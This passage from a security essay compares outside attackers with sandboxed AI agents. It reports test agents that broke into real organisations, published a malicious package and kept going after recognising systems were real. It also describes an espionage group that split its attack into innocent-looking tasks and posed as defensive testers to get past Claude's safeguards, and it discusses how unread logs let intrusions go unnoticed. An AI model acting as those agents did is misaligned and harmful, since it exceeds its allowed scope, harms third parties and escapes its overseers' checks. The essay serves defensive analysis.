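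The researchers also projected that, if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, the observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. That projection is probably too optimistic. Even no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions wouldn't rule out a rate of one in 10,000, and at that rate false alarms would greatly outnumber the conversations the observer found. An observer could still use such a classifier to choose whom to watch more closely.

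OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to the packets. In the researchers' test, this reduced the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending several words at once and adding fake packets had similarly modest effects on the most resistant model, though larger batches worked well for most other models. McDonald and Bar Or still thought the random text probably made the attack impractical with current methods.

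An outsider can also share hardware with strangers by using the same chatbot. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research on services that save time by reusing work from similar prompts. An attacker could send guesses and learn what other users had asked by seeing which guesses got faster replies. Whisper Leak and this attack expose users' conversations, but neither gives the attacker control of a server or a copy of the weights.

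### What an agent shares with its own model

When an agent's harness sends its commands to separate machines, the sandbox where they run doesn't share an accelerator with the agent's weights, so a side channel in the sandbox couldn't read the weights. The side channel might still expose another agent's key or another customer's data on the same host.

An AI developer can lose this separation if agents run experiments on accelerators that also serve models. The developer can prevent this by reserving some accelerators exclusively for serving. Ristenpart and colleagues give cloud customers much the same advice, and it has the same drawback, since some of the reserved hardware will sit idle.

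There is no public report of an AI agent successfully using a side channel outside a demonstration. The Trail of Bits agent's attempt to use hardware flaws was too unreliable. The agents that attacked OpenAI and Hugging Face relied on software flaws and stolen credentials, which were quicker and gave them far more access. SandboxEscapeBench excludes hardware side channels, so it doesn't measure how well models can use them.

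Successful attacks might also go unreported. Sorensen and Khlaaf note that a victim of LeftoverLocals has almost no way to notice the theft, because the system doesn't record reads of leftover memory. A company has a better chance of catching its own agent than of catching an outsider who rents a virtual machine on the same hardware, because it can log the programs its agent writes and runs but not the outsider's.

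## What the outside attacker has: internet access, tools, time and privacy

An outside attacker can study a company, collect passwords, build tools and practise on his own computers. The company usually gets its first chance to notice him when he connects to one of its systems.

### Preparing in private

An outside attacker can often find a lot of useful information in public material. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports the view of Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that AI agents have changed which organisations attackers examine closely. Skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but computing power is cheap, so agents can search an ordinary company's forgotten websites, old programming interfaces and public code history.

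The same kind of search turns up credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys and passwords that developers had left inside. These, together with stolen GitHub credentials, led to most of the criminal's confirmed break-ins. Attackers can also buy access to networks from other criminals who have already broken into them. Criminals in the same loose group also stole a victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

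An outsider can also choose his tools, including the AI model, while an inside agent normally can't exchange itself for a more capable or more willing one. ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026, turns a plain-language objective into commands that AI agents carry out. It has no model of its own, so the attacker connects one. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially a cheap family from DeepSeek that showed no sign of refusing requests framed as security testing. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate.

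An attacker can use private machines to find and fix mistakes before an attack. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any version the products detected. The group waited until the products no longer detected the malware before moving it to disposable servers, from which victims would download it. A failed version used a little of the group's computing time and gave the victims no warning.

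Finally, people can help an outsider with things that software can't easily do, such as opening accounts, paying bills, answering the phone and walking into a building.

The table compares these resources with those of a sandboxed agent without internet access, and shows what the agent gains if it gets access.

| | Outside attacker | Confined agent | The same agent with egress |
|---|---|---|---|
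| **Reconnaissance** | Anything public | What it remembers from training and finds around it | Anything public |
| **Leaked credentials** | Can search for them or buy them | Only those within reach of the sandbox | Can search for them, but needs money to buy them |
| **Tools** | Any software, hardware or AI model he can get | Installed or mirrored software, and programs it writes | Also any free software that its sandbox can run |
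| **Machines for rehearsal** | His own or rented | Only the sandbox, which its operator can watch | Others only if it can pay for them or take them over |
| **Staging servers** | Rented or stolen | None | Free public services, or machines it takes over |
| **Human accomplices** | Yes, if he has or hires them | Normally none | Can contact people, but has to persuade or pay them |
| **Failing unseen** | Until he contacts the target | No, if the operator reads the logs | Partly, since the operator can still log what leaves the sandbox |

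Outbound internet access gives the agent immediate access to public information, but money, an identity and privacy are harder to get. In July, OpenAI's agents managed without all three by using other people's machines and passwords.

### The campaign run through Claude Code

A well-resourced outsider can combine these advantages with an AI system, as in a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. MITRE now lists the campaign in ATT&CK, with activity ranging from reconnaissance to data theft.

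A human operator entered a target. The group's software then divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests.

Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found. A person then decided whether to break in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. People also approved the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

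Otherwise, the group mainly used fairly ordinary open-source security tools, some of them on dedicated machines. Claude kept detailed records, so an operator could resume an interrupted attack or pass it to a colleague. The group also appears to have handed lasting access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. A confined agent whose run ends after a day can't pass on its work unless it can leave notes for other agents.

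The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller now, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face ten months later without a person checking anything.

The group did not have complete privacy because it was using Anthropic's model on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines avoids this kind of monitoring.

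Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude, so its account covers little of what the group did by other means. The method was evidently useful, because by September 2026 Anthropic had found it among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA has responded to many incidents involving AI tools. CISA thinks these tools let attackers work faster and attack more targets, but don't change the techniques they use or the weaknesses they exploit.

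### Test agents with an internet connection by mistake

Anthropic's test agents became outside attackers by accident. After OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the search had missed.

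In each case, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's system. A misconfigured network gave the agents an internet connection, one of the outsider's main resources, from the start, although their instructions said they had none. They worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

Claude Mythos 5's run shows that an attacker with internet access can still be held up by the lack of a phone number or the money to pay for one. The model reached the internet by its 30th action, and by its 69th it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It didn't succeed until about its 1,400th. PyPI required an account, which required an email address, and the email services Claude tried wanted a phone number. It looked for a free number, then for money to pay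 for one, and found neither, before finding a free email service that PyPI accepted. A human attacker with a few dollars could have got a phone number in minutes.

Once the package was public, 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages. Claude used credentials leaked from one of these companies to get into its database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour.

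The other attacks took less preparation. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the system was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic replayed parts of the run. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

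According to the July account, the first three break-ins exploited basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and services that didn't require a login. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion, although the agents had not tried to hide. Anthropic had also missed the break-ins, at least one of which dated from April, even though it held a transcript of everything the agent did. An operator's ability to watch an agent takes away the agent's privacy only if a person or program checks what it does.

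These cases are better evidence of what such agents can do with a connection than of how often they would attack a stranger. At first, Anthropic thought the main causes were the misconfiguration and the agents' mistaken belief that everything was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and biased in their reasoning. When it showed individual pieces of evidence from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% to come from real systems. The original agent had clearly said that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

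AISI reports a separate incident in a test of seven models over 122 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### What it is worth to fail unseen

A simple model shows why privacy matters so much. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If an attempt fails, a defender notices and stops the attack with probability *d*. Otherwise the attacker tries again.

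Let *P* be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. He either succeeds immediately, or fails without being stopped and is back where he started:

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*

Solving this gives:

*P* = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

If an attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt and defenders have a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping him after each failure, he gets about 91 attempts on average and eventually succeeds about 91% of the time. If their chance of stopping him after each failure is one in ten, he gets about nine attempts on average and succeeds about 9% of the time.

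| Chance of success per attempt (*s*) | *d* = 0.1% | *d* = 1% | *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Rehearsing in private lets an attacker raise *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while *d*, the chance that a failed attempt gets him stopped, is still zero. If he improves his method on his own machines until it works half the time, he has a 91% chance of eventually succeeding against a defender who has a one-in-ten chance of stopping him after each failure. A confined agent may have to make its early attempts on the real system, where its operator can see them. But its failed attempts may look like part of its job, which lowers *d*.

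The model assumes that *s* and *d* stay the same, which is unlikely because attackers learn from failure and defenders may become more alert. It also assumes unlimited attempts. If an agent's run ends after 50 attempts, the 91% falls to 39%, while the 9% barely changes because defenders have usually stopped the attack by then. More time therefore helps an attacker most when they are unlikely to be caught.

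The least realistic assumption may be that defenders stop every attack they detect. OpenAI's staff noticed the port sweep in June and let the run continue. Even defenders who mean to act can be slow. Roth points out that an alert may arrive within seconds, but the decision to take a live system offline "can still take an hour". If defenders detect 10% of failures but act on only a tenth of those, *d* is 1%, and the attacker's chance in the first row rises from 9% to 50%.

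An outsider whose attack is stopped can also try again from a new server or choose another victim. With a 9% chance against each of 30 independent targets, he would expect to get into about three. The 2025 campaign was similar, with about 30 targets and a handful of successes, although nobody knows its real values of *s* and *d*.

Defenders can raise *d* without knowing how an attack will work by setting up decoy systems, which legitimate users have no reason to touch. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends decoys and, according to Help Net Security, expects AI attack tools to run into them because the tools currently favour speed over stealth. Decoys also make rehearsal less useful, because an attacker can't practise against a trap he doesn't know exists, as he could against a security product he has bought.

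### The UK test on a hardened network

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as that of a fictional research company, with three separately managed groups of Windows machines and accounts. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include an attack route. The models started on a computer with common hacking tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the research group's machines.

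Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

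AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and given the network automated protection but no active defenders. Some Windows credential protections were also off, and the systems lacked the latest updates. The models had no internet access.

They had more network access than AISI intended, however. They were supposed to break into the company's external machines first, but they skipped this step because a mistake in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services directly. In AISI's words, they started from "a position of assumed compromise".

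This greatly reduces the test's value as evidence about outsiders. An outsider's chance of success is his chance of getting in multiplied by his chance of reaching his goal from there, and Zero Energy measured only the second part. If he has a 10% chance of getting in, his overall chance is still only 10% even with a model that never fails afterwards. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large UK organisations started with public-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts or remote services, which are all ways of getting in.

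The result is much better evidence about attackers already on the internal network, whether they are criminals who bought access from other criminals or AI agents that the company put there. It may understate the danger from some of these agents, because they start with a working credential as well as a connection.

The test had no active defenders, which affects both positions. In the detection model, *d* was close to zero, so an attacker with any chance of success will get through given enough attempts. The test therefore shows that the Astra models could find a route and had enough time to do it, but not whether they could do so before someone stopped them. Their typical times were still far shorter than two weeks, the median time that intruders in Mandiant's data went unnoticed.

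The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. That is reasonable, since a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results, and an attacker with internet access could look up newly published flaws. But the findings don't set a minimum for an outsider's chance of breaking into a company. Peter Haigh of the UK's NCSC said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it was perhaps likely that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

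GPT-6 Astra has also failed to break some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the highest category.

An outsider would currently have to get past the safeguards on the Astra models. Haigh expects this obstacle to be temporary, because open-weight models are four to six months behind and should have comparable hacking abilities during 2027. A criminal could then run one privately, and the price probably wouldn't deter him.

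Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If AISI uses the same model, tools and budget for both, the difference in success rates will measure how much the starting position matters on that network.
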